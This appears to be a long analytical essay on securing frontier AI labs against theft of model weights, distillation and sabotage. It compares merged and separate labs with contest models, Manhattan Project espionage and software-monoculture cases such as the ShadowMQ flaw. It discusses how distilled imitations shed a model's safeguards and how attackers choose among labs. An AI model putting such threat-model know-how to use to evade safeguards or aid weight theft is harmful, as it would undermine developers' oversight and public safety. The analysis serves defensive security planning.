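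Distillation gives a rival an imitation of the model, which the rival still has to train on its own chips. But Anthropic found in experiments that fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected could significantly improve coding and reasoning. The imitation could also become better at dangerous tasks in biology or hacking, even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, and it did not inherit the original's safeguards.

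So when a model is on sale, learning from its answers can be an easier way to copy its abilities than stealing its weights. If rivals can learn most of what they want this way, better protection of the weights will do less to stop them than the theory of the weakest lab suggests. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public can't use, and theft may be the only way to get the abilities of such models.

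Distillation has its own weakest-link problem, because a company that one lab blocks can go to another lab with a similar model and weaker checks, as Zhipu did. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, OpenAI's Astra had become the favourite target by early November. A single project would leave distillers with only one American frontier developer to try.

Separate labs can achieve part of this by warning one another. By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. A bill before the House would have the government identify the Chinese and Russian organisations responsible and consider sanctions against them. If a warning from one lab led all the others to block the same customer, having several sellers would matter much less.

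### Discounting a lab by how far it trails

The plain weakest-link rule treats a lab's security as equally important whether its model leads the field or is nearly obsolete. A better measure gives less weight to labs that trail. Let w be the value of a lab's model to a thief, as a share of the value of the leading model. If a lab is g months behind the leader and open-weight models are L months behind, a simple choice is

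w = 1 − g/L

with w set to zero for any lab further behind than the open-weight models. A thief who robs several labs will use the best model he gets. If the labs are numbered from the most to the least capable, the expected value of his best stolen model is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂(1 − p₁) + w₃p₃(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + …

Each term is the value of one lab's model, w, multiplied by the chance that the thief gets that model and nothing better. When all the labs' models are equally valuable, every w is 1, and the sum equals the chance of at least one theft.

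The table uses the earlier example of four labs at 5 percent and a weak one at 40 percent, with open-weight models four months behind. Its results are percentages of the leading model's value. All the inputs except the four-month lag are invented.

| Position of the weak lab | Expected loss now | If the weak lab improves to 5% | If the four strong labs improve to 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the others | 51% | 23% | 46% |
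| 3.5 months behind the others | 23% | 19% | 14% |
| 3 months ahead of the others | 43% | 9% | 41% |

A weak lab that trails by 3.5 months adds only 4 percentage points to the 19 percent expected loss from the four strong labs alone. In that case, money is better spent on the strong labs, contrary to the weakest-link rule.

If the weak lab is three months ahead, it accounts for nearly all of the danger. Raising its security to the others' standard cuts the expected loss from 43 to 9 percent, while improving the other four barely helps. A single project with a 20 percent chance of theft would be much safer than the group as it stands, but riskier than the group with the weak lab improved.

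The discount depends heavily on how far open-weight models lag. If the true lag were eight months because the labs were holding back their best work, the laggard in the second row would still have a fairly valuable model, and the expected loss would be 37 percent instead of 23 percent.

The least secure lab can set the level for all, even if its model trails the others, when a thief only needs a model that is good enough. A terrorist group that wants help with a biological weapon is one example. Suppose the laggard's model is good enough for this and no open-weight model is yet. If the group can pay for only one break-in and knows which lab is weakest, it has a 40 percent chance of getting the model. Better security at the four strong labs doesn't change that chance, but bringing the laggard up to their standard cuts it to 5 percent.

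A group that wants a model's help with weapons might not be able to steal one. Google DeepMind reasons that the people who would gain most from such help have low to medium resources, and are unlikely to pose a substantial threat to weights at the level of RAND's OC3 attackers. It uses this to justify SL2+ for models that could help them. This reasoning doesn't account for a more capable thief who steals the model and then sells or publishes it. Because of that risk, a poorly secured lab remains dangerous until open-weight models have the same ability as its own, after which securing the lab no longer keeps that ability from anyone.

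### Suppliers and foreign labs

Merging the labs would not remove every weak link, because a single project would still buy software, equipment and services from outside. According to Mowshowitz, testers reached Anthropic's internal messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, in October 2026 by exploiting flaws in third-party products. He adds that OpenAI also relies heavily on Slack. Reading a lab's messages falls well short of copying its weights, but it can directly reveal algorithmic secrets.

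Suppose a project has 20 suppliers, each with a 1 percent chance a year of giving an attacker a way in. The chance that at least one does is about 18 percent a year, even if the project's own staff make no mistakes. If five labs had 20 suppliers each, ten of them shared by all five, there would be 60 different suppliers and the chance would rise to about 45 percent. These figures are illustrative, and an attacker who got in through a supplier would usually need to take several more steps. A merger would therefore reduce this risk if the new project settled on one set of suppliers, but not if each team kept its old ones. The remaining suppliers may also have other customers. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

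Foreign labs would also remain outside an American or Western project. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Labs that far behind are a poor substitute for a thief who wants the best model, but they become targets for a thief who only needs a model above some dangerous level as soon as their models reach that level.

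Suppose, with invented numbers, that five domestic labs each have a 10 percent chance of losing such a model to theft, and that merging them would create one project with a 20 percent chance. The merger would reduce the chance of at least one theft from 41 to 20 percent. If a foreign lab also has such a model and a 30 percent chance of losing it, the merger would reduce the chance from 59 to 44 percent, a benefit of 15 percentage points instead of 21. If the foreign lab publishes its weights, as several Chinese developers do, nobody needs to steal the model.

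A well-protected project then gains time, and how much depends on where foreign progress comes from. If Chinese labs would reach the same level through their own research, perfect security in America would delay their getting the dangerous ability by no more than their current lag. If they depend heavily on distillation, a project that stopped selling its best models could lengthen the lag. Several labs could do the same only if all labs with comparable models held them back or were about equally good at blocking distillers.

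## How much harder attackers try against a single project

Merging the labs into a single project would leave attackers fewer targets, but it may also give them more reason to attack the one that remains. Forethought expects a single project to have more resources than any one lab, and so better models to steal. It also thinks a merger would signal that the United States considered AGI a national priority, which could lead China to try harder to steal the weights. The attacks might also start earlier, leaving the project less time to build its defences.

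On RAND's scale of attackers, the increase in effort could be large. If China now runs a standard $10 million operation against each of five labs, it spends $50 million. If it then made the merged project a top priority, it might spend up to $1 billion, or 20 times as much. But if the labs are already top priorities, merging them might not increase the effort, and outsiders can't tell which is the case.

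### Equal capability or equal date

One commenter on Forethought's note objected that it compares a more capable single project with less capable labs on the same date. The danger from a theft depends mainly on what the stolen model can do, so the commenter proposed comparing the two arrangements when their models reach the same level of capability, even if the single project gets there first. The weights would then be equally worth stealing, but the single project would probably have better security, so merging would reduce the chance of theft.

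Forethought's researchers said they were somewhat confused about this, but tentatively thought a single project would give China more motive to attack, even at equal capability. If China saw the United States commit its resources to one project, it would have more reason to believe that AGI mattered more than anything else and that the United States intended to dominate.

Another objection was that this is not really an incentive, since it doesn't appeal to China's rational self-interest. Forethought changed the word to "motivation". But a rational government can learn something about a technology's value from what its rival does. Suppose China thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AGI is worth 20 and a 70 percent chance that it is worth only 4. The prize is then worth 8.8 on average. If the merger persuades China that the higher value has a 60 percent chance, the average rises to 13.6,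 although the model itself is no better. (These numbers are invented.)

This effect is small if China already wants the technology, because it then has a strong reason to steal it from private labs and may learn little from a merger. The signal also depends on why the United States merges the labs. A project meant to make AI safe might alarm China less than one meant to beat China, though Forethought thinks the second motive is much more likely.

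Even when projects are compared at equal capability, the date they reach it matters, because security takes time to build. Suppose a single project adds 6 units of defence a year and reaches a dangerous level of capability in two years, while each separate lab adds 4 units a year and reaches that level in three. Both have 12 units of defence when they get there, so the single project is no better defended, even though it builds security faster. If bureaucracy slowed the single project down instead, as several commenters expected, it would have more time to prepare.

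Another reply was that an early theft may do little harm, because the stolen model would be neither dangerous nor able to speed up research much. Forethought answered that strong security might not be in place by the time models became dangerous. An early intrusion can also give a spy lasting access. For example, an engineer recruited while the project's models are still weak may be able to steal a much better one later.

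### A contest between a thief and a defender

A simple model shows how much extra defence a larger prize requires. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, describes attacks as contests in which each side's chance depends on how much both invest. In the simplest version, an attacker who spends a against a defence of d succeeds with probability a/(a + d). If the prize is worth V to him, he wants to maximise his expected profit:

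V·a/(a + d) − a

He should keep spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit to his expected winnings. This happens when V·d/(a + d)² = 1, or a = √(Vd) − d. Substituting this into a/(a + d) gives his chance of success:

1 − √(d/V)

If d is at least as large as V, he can't make a profit and doesn't attack.

Suppose one lab has a defence of 4 and its model is worth 9 to a thief. The thief spends 2 and succeeds 33 percent of the time. If a merger doubles the prize to 18 but leaves the defence at 4, he spends about 4.5 and succeeds 53 percent of the time. If the merger also doubles the defence to 8, his chance falls back to 33 percent, but he still spends twice as much as he did before the merger. All the numbers in this model are illustrative.

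The thief's chance of success depends only on the ratio of the defence, d, to the prize, V. A merged project is therefore harder to steal from than one of the original labs only if its defence grows by a larger factor than the prize. For example, if the prize doubles and the defence triples, the thief's chance falls to 18 percent.

Better defence can make an attacker try harder, but only when the defence is weak. For a given prize, his spending peaks at a quarter of the prize's value, when the defender also spends a quarter. More defence beyond that point reduces his spending. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds a similar peak in a different model, at about 37 percent of the effort that the potential gain would justify. In both models, a strong enough defence stops the attacker from trying.

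So far the defence has been fixed, but a project with more to lose will also spend more on protection. Hausken lets both sides choose their spending at the same time. If they pay the same for each unit of effort and the model is worth twice as much to its owner as to the thief, the thief has a 33 percent chance of success under his equations. Doubling the model's value to both sides leaves that chance unchanged. If merging also halves the cost of each unit of protection, the chance drops to 20 percent. Economies of scale can therefore make a merger worthwhile even when it raises the model's value to the thief.

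Concentration may also change how much an advantage in spending matters. Hausken expects attacks on concentrated targets to be more intense and tend towards winner-takes-all, while attacks on dispersed targets are less intense and neither side easily gains an advantage. In his formula, greater intensity means raising both sides' investments to a higher power. If a thief spends 2 against a defence of 4, squaring both numbers lowers his chance of success from 33 to 20 percent. If he spends 8 against the same defence, squaring raises it from 67 to 80 percent. Concentration would then help a project that outspends its attackers and hurt one that spends less than they do. Hausken's examples come from warfare, and nobody has measured how intense the contest over an AI lab is.

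### Limited budgets, punishment and several targets

In the model, the thief can spend any amount, which is more realistic for a major state than for a criminal gang. The table also includes a gang that can spend at most 1.

| Target | State's spending | State's chance | Gang's spending | Gang's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab: defence 4, prize 9 | 2 | 33% | 1 | 20% |
| Merged project: defence 4, prize 18 | 4.5 | 53% | 1 | 20% |
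| Merged project: defence 8, prize 18 | 4 | 33% | 1 | 11% |

Once the gang is spending all it can, a more valuable target can't make it spend more, so any improvement in defence reduces its chance of success. Forethought reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. It thinks merging is more likely to keep AI from less capable thieves than to stop China, which has some of the most capable attackers and an especially strong motive to steal. The model's result also suggests that a merger could do a lot to keep weights away from terrorists while barely changing the military competition with China.

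A commenter pointed out that better security still makes theft harder for China, and so less attractive. In the model too, more defence always lowers the state's chance of success if the prize stays the same. But Forethought claims that the prize would be larger for China with a single project, partly because China might have less hope of building AGI first without stealing it.

Better security can give rivals more reason to steal a project's weights. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a forum post, argues that the winner of a race to AGI keeps its lead for longer if nobody can steal its weights. Losing the race is then worse for its rival. The post is about the incentive to race, but a rival that expects to fall far behind also has more reason to attempt a difficult theft.

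The threat of punishment can deter an attack even when the theft would be profitable. In the basic model, the attacker's expected profit is (√V − √d)², where V is the value of the prize and d is the strength of the defence. His expected profit is 1 if he attacks a lab with a prize of 9 and a defence of 4, and 2 if a merger doubles both. If he expects to lose 1.8 from sanctions or retaliation, he leaves the single lab alone but attacks the merged project, although his chance of success is the same. A government might threaten harsher punishment for an attack on its own national project, which could restore the deterrent if the government can identify the thief.

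What an attacker can steal also depends on how long he keeps his access. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender who first decides how much to spend on finding flaws before an attack and on repairing them after one, and an attacker who then decides how hard to search for flaws. In the numerical experiments, faster repairs could shorten break-ins without making them less likely. For an AI project, shorter break-ins would reduce what a spy could gain by collecting new methods over several years, but would do little about weights he had already copied.

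The defender must also guess what resources the attacker has and how much he values the target. *Choosing what to protect when attacker resources and asset valuations are uncertain* shows that this uncertainty can change which assets are worth defending. The uncertainty matters a great deal for a merged project, which may not know whether a rival considers it a routine target or a top priority.

The largest omission is that separate labs give a thief several targets. A commenter on Forethought's note imagined a thief with a 50 percent chance of success against a single project, but only 33 percent against each of three labs, because his resources are split and he cares less. If the attempts are independent, he still has a 70 percent chance of at least one success. His chance at each lab would have to fall to about 21 percent for the three together to be as safe as the single project.

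The contest model can include this choice. Suppose n equally good labs each have defence d, and the thief needs only one copy. His best plan is to divide his spending evenly, and his chance of at least one success is

1 − (d/V)^(n/(n + 1))

With five labs, a defence of 4 at each and a prize of 9, the chance that an attack succeeds against at least one lab is 49 percent, compared with 33 percent for one lab alone. A merged project with a defence of 4 is safer than the five together unless the prize rises above about 15.5, or 1.7 times its original value. With a defence of 8, the prize could more than triple before the merged project became less safe than the five. The merged project can be safer than the whole group even if its defence grows proportionally less than the prize, but it is safer than a typical lab only if its defence grows proportionally more.

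There may also be several attackers. In a model by Hausken and Bier, one particularly strong attacker can take so much of the asset that the others withdraw because too little is left for them. This protects model weights less well, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original for the next thief.

### Sabotage of the only project

Merging a country's labs into one project helps saboteurs more than thieves. When a country has several comparable labs, disabling the leader might set the country's frontier back by only about three months, since recent leads have not lasted much longer than that. If the country has only one project and repairs take a year, a rival that disables it gains a year.

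A saboteur also needs a much stronger reason to stop every lab than to stop one. In the contest model, attacking a sole project with a defence of 4 is profitable once stopping it is worth more than 4. With two labs, each with a defence of 4, stopping both must be worth more than 32, because the saboteur must mount two attacks and succeed in both. With five labs, the threshold is about 244. A merged project with all five labs' defences combined would deter a saboteur only while stopping it was worth less than 20. The advantage of separate labs is smaller if they all depend on the same power grid or supplier.

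A merged project could recover some of this protection by keeping copies and working equipment at several sites. Hausken and Levitin (2008), in *Efficiency of Even Separation of Parallel Elements with Variable Contest Intensity*, study a defender who must divide money between separating parts of a system and guarding them. The benefit of separation depends on whether the system can still work after losing some parts. A backup site helps against a bomb if it can take over the training run, but every extra site with a copy of the weights gives thieves another target.

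A rival that sees a single project as a bid for dominance might go beyond covert sabotage. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his co-authors warned that a Manhattan Project for AGI "risks prompting hostile countermeasures" (quoted in Slashdot, *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, 2025). According to Forethought, China might try to slow the United States down by, for example, blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but wants the leaders of any such project to plan for sabotage, threats of military action and theft of the model weights.

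Protection against theft could encourage sabotage. China would have less reason to destroy an American project if it could copy the model soon after it was finished. If security made copying impossible, disabling the project might be the only quick way to stop the United States from pulling ahead. A merged project would then need to guard its power supply and chips as carefully as its weights.

A sole facility can be fragile, as two cases from the Second World War show. Germany's nuclear research relied on heavy water from one plant at Vemork in Norway, which Norwegian commandos sabotaged in February 1943. The plant was running again within months, and the Allies had to bomb it and then sink a ferry carrying its remaining stock. Germany also had other reasons for failing to build a bomb, so the effect of the sabotage is uncertain. In March 1945 a drifting Japanese balloon bomb hit a power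 line and briefly shut down the three American reactors at Hanford, which made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. The hit was accidental, since Japan did not know about the reactors.

### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known case of a state developing a decisive technology in one secret project. Some advocates of centralised AI see it as a model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a similar programme for AGI.

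General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to limit what people knew to what they needed for their own work. About 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak, and most had no idea that they were helping to build a bomb. Security officers investigated staff, censored the mail at the Los Alamos laboratory and monitored telephone calls. Famous physicists travelled under false names. But Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, persuaded Groves to let scientists there discuss their problems across departments, because strict separation would have slowed the design of the bomb.

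At least four people in the project gave secrets to the Soviet Union.

| Spy | Position | What he passed on | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | German-born physicist in the British team, at Los Alamos from 1944 | Work on uranium enrichment and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb | Confessed in 1950 and served nine years in prison |
| Theodore Hall | American physicist who arrived at Los Alamos aged 18 | Information about implosion, the use of explosives to compress the plutonium | Never prosecuted |
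| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Sketches of parts used to shape the explosives | Arrested in 1950 and served more than nine years |
| George Koval | Army technician at Oak Ridge and Dayton, trained by Soviet military intelligence | Information about nuclear materials, probably including the polonium used to trigger the bomb | Left for the Soviet Union in 1948 |

The authorities caught none of these spies during the war. Compartments limited what Greenglass could see, but Fuchs worked in the theoretical division and understood the whole design. With several spies, Soviet scientists could check one account against another.

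The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, using a close copy of the American plutonium design. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one or two years. Some think it saved less, because a shortage of uranium slowed the programme more than a lack of knowledge did. Soviet leaders also distrusted the stolen information and had their scientists verify much of it.

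The case is strong evidence that a single state project with strict security can lose its most important secrets to a determined rival, but much weaker evidence that several projects would have kept them better, since nobody ran comparable private bomb projects. Some of the leaks came from the looser parts of a divided Allied effort. Fuchs had started spying in Britain in 1941, and the Americans accepted British assurances about him instead of vetting him thoroughly themselves. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in the Canadian branch, gave the Soviet Union samples of uranium. One strict vetting system might have stopped Fuchs, although Hall and Greenglass got through the American one.

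Germany and Japan seem to have learned very little about the Manhattan Project. This is consistent with Forethought's expectation that a single project would keep out some attackers but not the most determined one. But Germany had decided that a bomb was unlikely to affect the war, so it may not have tried hard enough to test the defences.

The timing of Soviet interest in the bomb supports both sides of the argument about signals. Soviet intelligence knew about Britain's bomb research in 1941, before the United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942, so it didn't need a huge American programme to become interested. But in 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. A merged AI project could reveal its existence in the same way if its researchers suddenly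 stopped publishing and its best models disappeared from the market.

Hall later said that he had feared an American monopoly on nuclear weapons. He and Fuchs both volunteered, so the Soviet Union got some of its best information without finding and recruiting a spy. The contest model misses the danger from volunteers because it assumes that an attacker's chance of success depends on how much he spends. A single project that seemed likely to give one country lasting dominance might lead some of its own staff to volunteer in the same way, even if foreign governments spent no more on espionage.

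The spies mostly took know-how, which is also the hardest part of an AI project to contain. None of them could smuggle out a reactor or enough plutonium for a bomb, so the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium and build its own factories. A state that stole an AI model's weights could use the model without equivalent work, as long as it had enough chips to run it.

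## Identical and diverse defences

Separate labs protect a country against sabotage only if one attack can't disable all of them, and that depends on how alike their defences are. A monoculture is a group of systems that share the same components. Its failures are correlated, meaning that they tend to happen together, because one flaw affects every system. A merger would replace several labs' designs with one, which saves money but exposes everything to the same possible flaws.

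### The warning about Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security specialists, is the best-known warning about monoculture. It argued that the dominance of Microsoft's operating systems endangered everyone who relied on computers, including people who used other systems. Windows had 94 percent of the US consumer market in 2002, so someone who wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, could expect to find the same flaws on nearly every computer it reached. The trade association that published the report had long opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, though it said the specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

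Geer and colleagues distinguish spare capacity from diversity. A backup generator helps when the main one breaks down by chance, but a second computer with the same flaw doesn't help against an attack that can reach both. Protecting against such an attack requires more than one kind of system.

Popular products also carry an extra risk, which the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) calls a "monoculture penalty", because attackers prefer products that offer more victims and an infection spreads faster when most of the computers it reaches are vulnerable. *Risks of Monoculture* gives the example of the Blaster worm, which infected more than 1.4 million Windows systems within a month in August 2003.

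In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer calculated how low each user's risk must be to protect an organisation if any infection spreads through all of it. An organisation with 5,000 users has an even chance of going down when each user's risk is about 1 in 7,200. If five labs with separate networks had 1,000 users each, at the same risk per user, each lab would have a 13 percent chance of going down. At least one would go down half the time, but all five would do so about 0.004 percent of the time. A merged project could get much of this protection by dividing its network into isolated parts.

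The 2003 report does not clearly count against a single AI project. Geer and colleagues thought society could protect unique, valuable targets, such as military computers, by concentrating enough trained people around them. They worried mainly about the millions of ordinary machines that nobody could guard this way. A merged AI project would be a unique target, and its supporters want to defend it in the same way.

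### What counts as failure

Suppose each defence has a 10 percent chance of having a flaw that lets an attacker defeat it. Identical defences all have the flaw or all lack it, while any flaws in independent defences are separate. The first row of the table repeats the earlier result for theft, and the other rows apply the same invented numbers to sabotage and to defences in series.

| What counts as failure | Identical defences | Independent defences |
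|---|---|---|
| A thief gets into at least one of five labs | 10% | 41% |
| A saboteur halts all five labs | 10% | 0.001% |
| An attacker gets through two defences in series around one target | 10% | 1% |

Diversity across labs protects a country's ability to keep working on AI after an attack, but it does nothing to protect secrets, and it gives a thief more chances to get into at least one lab. Within a single project, diverse defences do protect secrets if an attacker has to defeat them one after another. If the project instead keeps copies of the weights on two different systems, a thief needs to defeat only one of them and succeeds 19 percent of the time.

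Five labs with identical defences have the same 10 percent risk on either of the first two measures as a single project with that defence, so merging them would not reduce the chance of a theft. A merger's security advantage over equally well-defended labs comes entirely from differences between the labs, as does the labs' advantage against sabotage.

The labs could also combine the two approaches. If all five used the same two different defences in series, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 1 percent without the labs merging, but the chance of losing all five would also be 1 percent. If each lab chose its own pair of defences, the chance of at least one theft would be about 5 percent, and a saboteur would have almost no chance of halting all five.

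The chance of at least one theft doesn't measure how much the thief takes. The thief gets into half a lab on average whether the defences are identical or independent, because a 10 percent chance of entering all five labs gives the same average as a separate 10 percent chance of entering each. In the earlier example of five labs that share four secret algorithmic methods and have six more each, identical defences expose an average of 3.4 methods and independent ones 4.6. But identical defences carry a 10 percent chance of losing all 34 methods at once, which would be far worse for a country that depends on its lead.

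### How independent real defences are

Real defences usually fall somewhere between identical and fully independent. In the next table, each defence still fails 10 percent of the time, but part of that risk comes from a flaw they all share. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Chance of a common flaw | At least one of five labs breached | All five breached | Two defences in series breached |
|---|---|---|---|
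| 0% | 41% | 0.001% | 1% |
| 1% | 39% | 1% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A 1 percent chance of a flaw shared by all five labs hardly changes the risk of at least one theft, but it makes the loss of all five about a thousand times more likely. The protection that separate labs provide against sabotage is therefore easy to lose, because one shared supplier could stop all five even if they differ in nearly everything else.

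Separate development doesn't guarantee independence either. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance, partly because different programmers made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Security engineers at different labs have often trained in the same places and read the same guides, so their designs may share weaknesses too.

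The attacker's skill is another reason defences fail together. Suppose that nine attackers in ten defeat any given defence 5 percent of the time, and the tenth, an expert, does so 55 percent of the time. The average is still 10 percent, but two defences in series fail 3.25 percent of the time, instead of the 1 percent expected if their failures were independent, and the expert causes most of those failures.

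According to Littlewood and Strigini, who study the reliability of computer systems, people are less willing to accept the value of redundancy and diversity against deliberate attacks than against accidents. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) wrote that the security benefit of software diversity was intuitive but nobody had properly quantified it.

### When diversity is worth its cost

The US Air Force faced this question in practice in 2007, when it planned to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), written with Ken Birman, reports the findings of a workshop on the plan. They found that the effect of a software monoculture depends on the kind of attack.

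| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of a monoculture |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | Mistakes in how someone set up a system | Helps the defender, because experts can perfect one setup |
| Technology attack | Errors in the software itself | Helps the attacker, because every machine has the same errors |
| Trust attack | Machines that trust one another too readily | Helps the defender, because there are fewer kinds of machine through which to get in |

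The workshop recommended going ahead with the uniform desktops because its participants thought that configuration attacks were the most common type. They couldn't confirm this because the government kept the data secret. They also expected attackers to switch to exploiting software flaws once the easy configuration mistakes were gone.

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) concluded that a monoculture combined with automatic, artificial diversity was a very sensible defence. For example, a computer can place a program's data at random locations in memory each time the program starts. The program does the same job on every machine, but an attack that relies on finding data in a particular place will usually crash it instead of taking control. A lab that fears theft would much prefer a crash to a break-in, but a crash may be what a saboteur wants.

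Bruce Schneier, one of the specialists behind the 2003 report, later expressed doubts in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He noted that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, networks and protective software. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought that experts could make one system far more secure than less expert staff could make two, and that a second system added little useful diversity.

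Schneier was mostly describing networks that an attacker can enter through any machine, and he is right that a second system adds a second way into such a network. His remark that two is little better than one is less accurate when the goal is for at least one system to survive. If two independent systems each have a 10 percent chance of being lost, the chance of losing both is 1 percent.

Crispin Cowan, chief scientist of the software company Immunix, doubted the value of diversity even for defences in series. In a 2003 discussion on a security mailing list, he argued that two different systems cost more than twice as much to run as one but take less than twice as much effort to defeat, because they share some design mistakes. He thought ordinary good practice was a better way to protect a single resource.

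His objection is strongest against rich attackers. If finding an unknown flaw costs $2 million per defence (an invented price), a criminal gang with $3 million can't afford to get through two defences, but a standard state operation with $10 million can. The second defence raises the state's costs but doesn't stop it. Multiplying 10 percent by 10 percent makes sense only if attackers can't reliably pay their way through each defence.

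Economists have mainly studied diversity as protection against outages. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* models a network whose computers share flaws and finds that simultaneous failures take longer to repair and cause a greater loss of service. In *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, Geer (2005) described another economic paper, in which adding a second platform lowered a firm's overall risk even if it was less secure than the first.

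For example, suppose a firm has 100 computers on a platform that fails 10 percent of the time, and moves half of them to another that fails 15 percent of the time. The average number of failed computers rises from 10 to 12.5. But if the damage grows with the square of the number that fail together, because the repair staff can't keep up, the expected damage falls by 30 percent. This would not hold for a lab that keeps a copy of its weights on each platform, because one successful theft would do nearly all the damage.

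Most firms choose uniformity anyway. Lawfare's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* attributes this to cost, because a single system is cheaper to buy and maintain, and it is easier to train staff on. The firm keeps these savings, while much of the added risk falls on others. AI labs have the same incentive to buy the systems that others use.

### Two encryptors from different suppliers

The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between secure sites, which puts two different defences in series. Thiergart and colleagues take this requirement from a National Security Agency principle that they call the "Rule of Two".

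A spy who taps the cable sees data that both devices have encrypted. If he knows a flaw in one manufacturer's device, he can remove that layer of encryption but not the other. Two copies of the same device would give much less protection, because a flaw in the firmware, chip design or key handling would probably let him remove both layers. Using the earlier illustrative numbers, his chance of reading the data would be 1 percent with different devices and 10 percent with identical ones.

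The rule protects secrecy but makes the link less reliable. The link stops working if either device breaks down, so if each has a 2 percent chance of failing in a month, the link has about a 4 percent chance. Thiergart and colleagues also repeat a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that diversity makes systems more complex and can lead to mistakes and unauthorised settings. Each site also needs staff who understand both products.

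The two devices are not completely independent, because both must meet the same US government standard for encryption equipment and may use the same approved encryption methods. Schneider points out that standards are themselves a form of monoculture. A weakness in a shared method could defeat both layers, even if different companies made the devices.

Thiergart and colleagues make this control compulsory only for encryptors. For other critical components, they want several suppliers "where feasible", and extra precautions where the market offers too little choice. Buying AI chips from several manufacturers would help a lab keep working if one had a problem, but it wouldn't provide two layers of protection, because each chip handles unencrypted weights by itself.

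Any number of labs can follow the rule, but few companies make devices of this quality. If there were four suitable manufacturers and each lab picked two at random, any two labs would have an 83 percent chance of sharing at least one. Each lab would still have two layers, but one compromised manufacturer could weaken several labs at once.

### What the labs have in common

There is no accepted way to measure how close the labs are to a monoculture. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination* notes that no threshold separates a monoculture from a diverse system. The main components can still be examined one by one.

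AI chips are only partly diverse. Google trains its models on chips it designs, OpenAI relies heavily on Nvidia's, and Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the main processors for nearly all of these chips. A flaw in one design might affect only some labs, while a blockade or an earthquake in Taiwan would eventually affect every lab. Anthropic's variety of chips protects it against a shortage of any one kind, but if it puts the same model weights on all three, a thief can choose whichever is easiest to attack.

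The labs also rent computers from the same few companies. By the end of 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A shared provider's buildings, administrators and management software become part of several labs' attack surface. The labs don't necessarily share machines or keys, though, and each can add its own encryption.

Labs across the industry also use much of the same software, including the Linux operating system, the Python programming language and the machine-learning library PyTorch. Thousands of people examine this software, which helps to find errors, but an error they miss can be present at every lab.

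In November 2025 the security company Oligo described a flaw it called ShadowMQ, which had spread through copied code among inference frameworks, the programs that run finished AI models. Oligo had first found it in Meta's Llama Stack, which accepted data over a network and unpacked it with a Python tool that can also run instructions hidden in the data. An attacker who could reach the connection might therefore take over the server.

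Meta fixed its program in October 2024. Oligo then found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. SGLang's developers acknowledged in a comment in one file that the code came from vLLM. Several developers issued fixes, but when Oligo published its findings, SGLang's fix was incomplete and Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable.

These frameworks came from different organisations, so a lab could have switched from one to another and believed it had gained some diversity. Copying also made repairs harder. When programs share a library, its maintainers can fix it once and every program can install the new version. Here each team had its own copy, so Meta's repair did not fix the others.

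Oligo reported a vulnerability, not a theft of weights, and a well-isolated server would have been hard for an outsider to reach. Frontier labs also write much of their own inference software, and nobody outside the labs knows how much of it uses code from the public frameworks.

Labs can also share a weakness through a contractor. Irregular sells security services and evaluates models' hacking abilities. In 2026, misconfigured tests at Irregular affected several developers that had separate staff, data centres and models but all used the same evaluator. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the incidents Anthropic reported on 30 July occurred in a third party's environment where someone had mistakenly left internet access open, and that Anthropic's internal security did not contribute to them.

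Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a common set of practices. These include checking before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, stating the limits of the exercise, and monitoring it as it runs. Monitoring may still catch a mistake in the network settings. The practices give each evaluator several different defences in series, but every evaluator that adopts them will share any gap in Anthropic's list.

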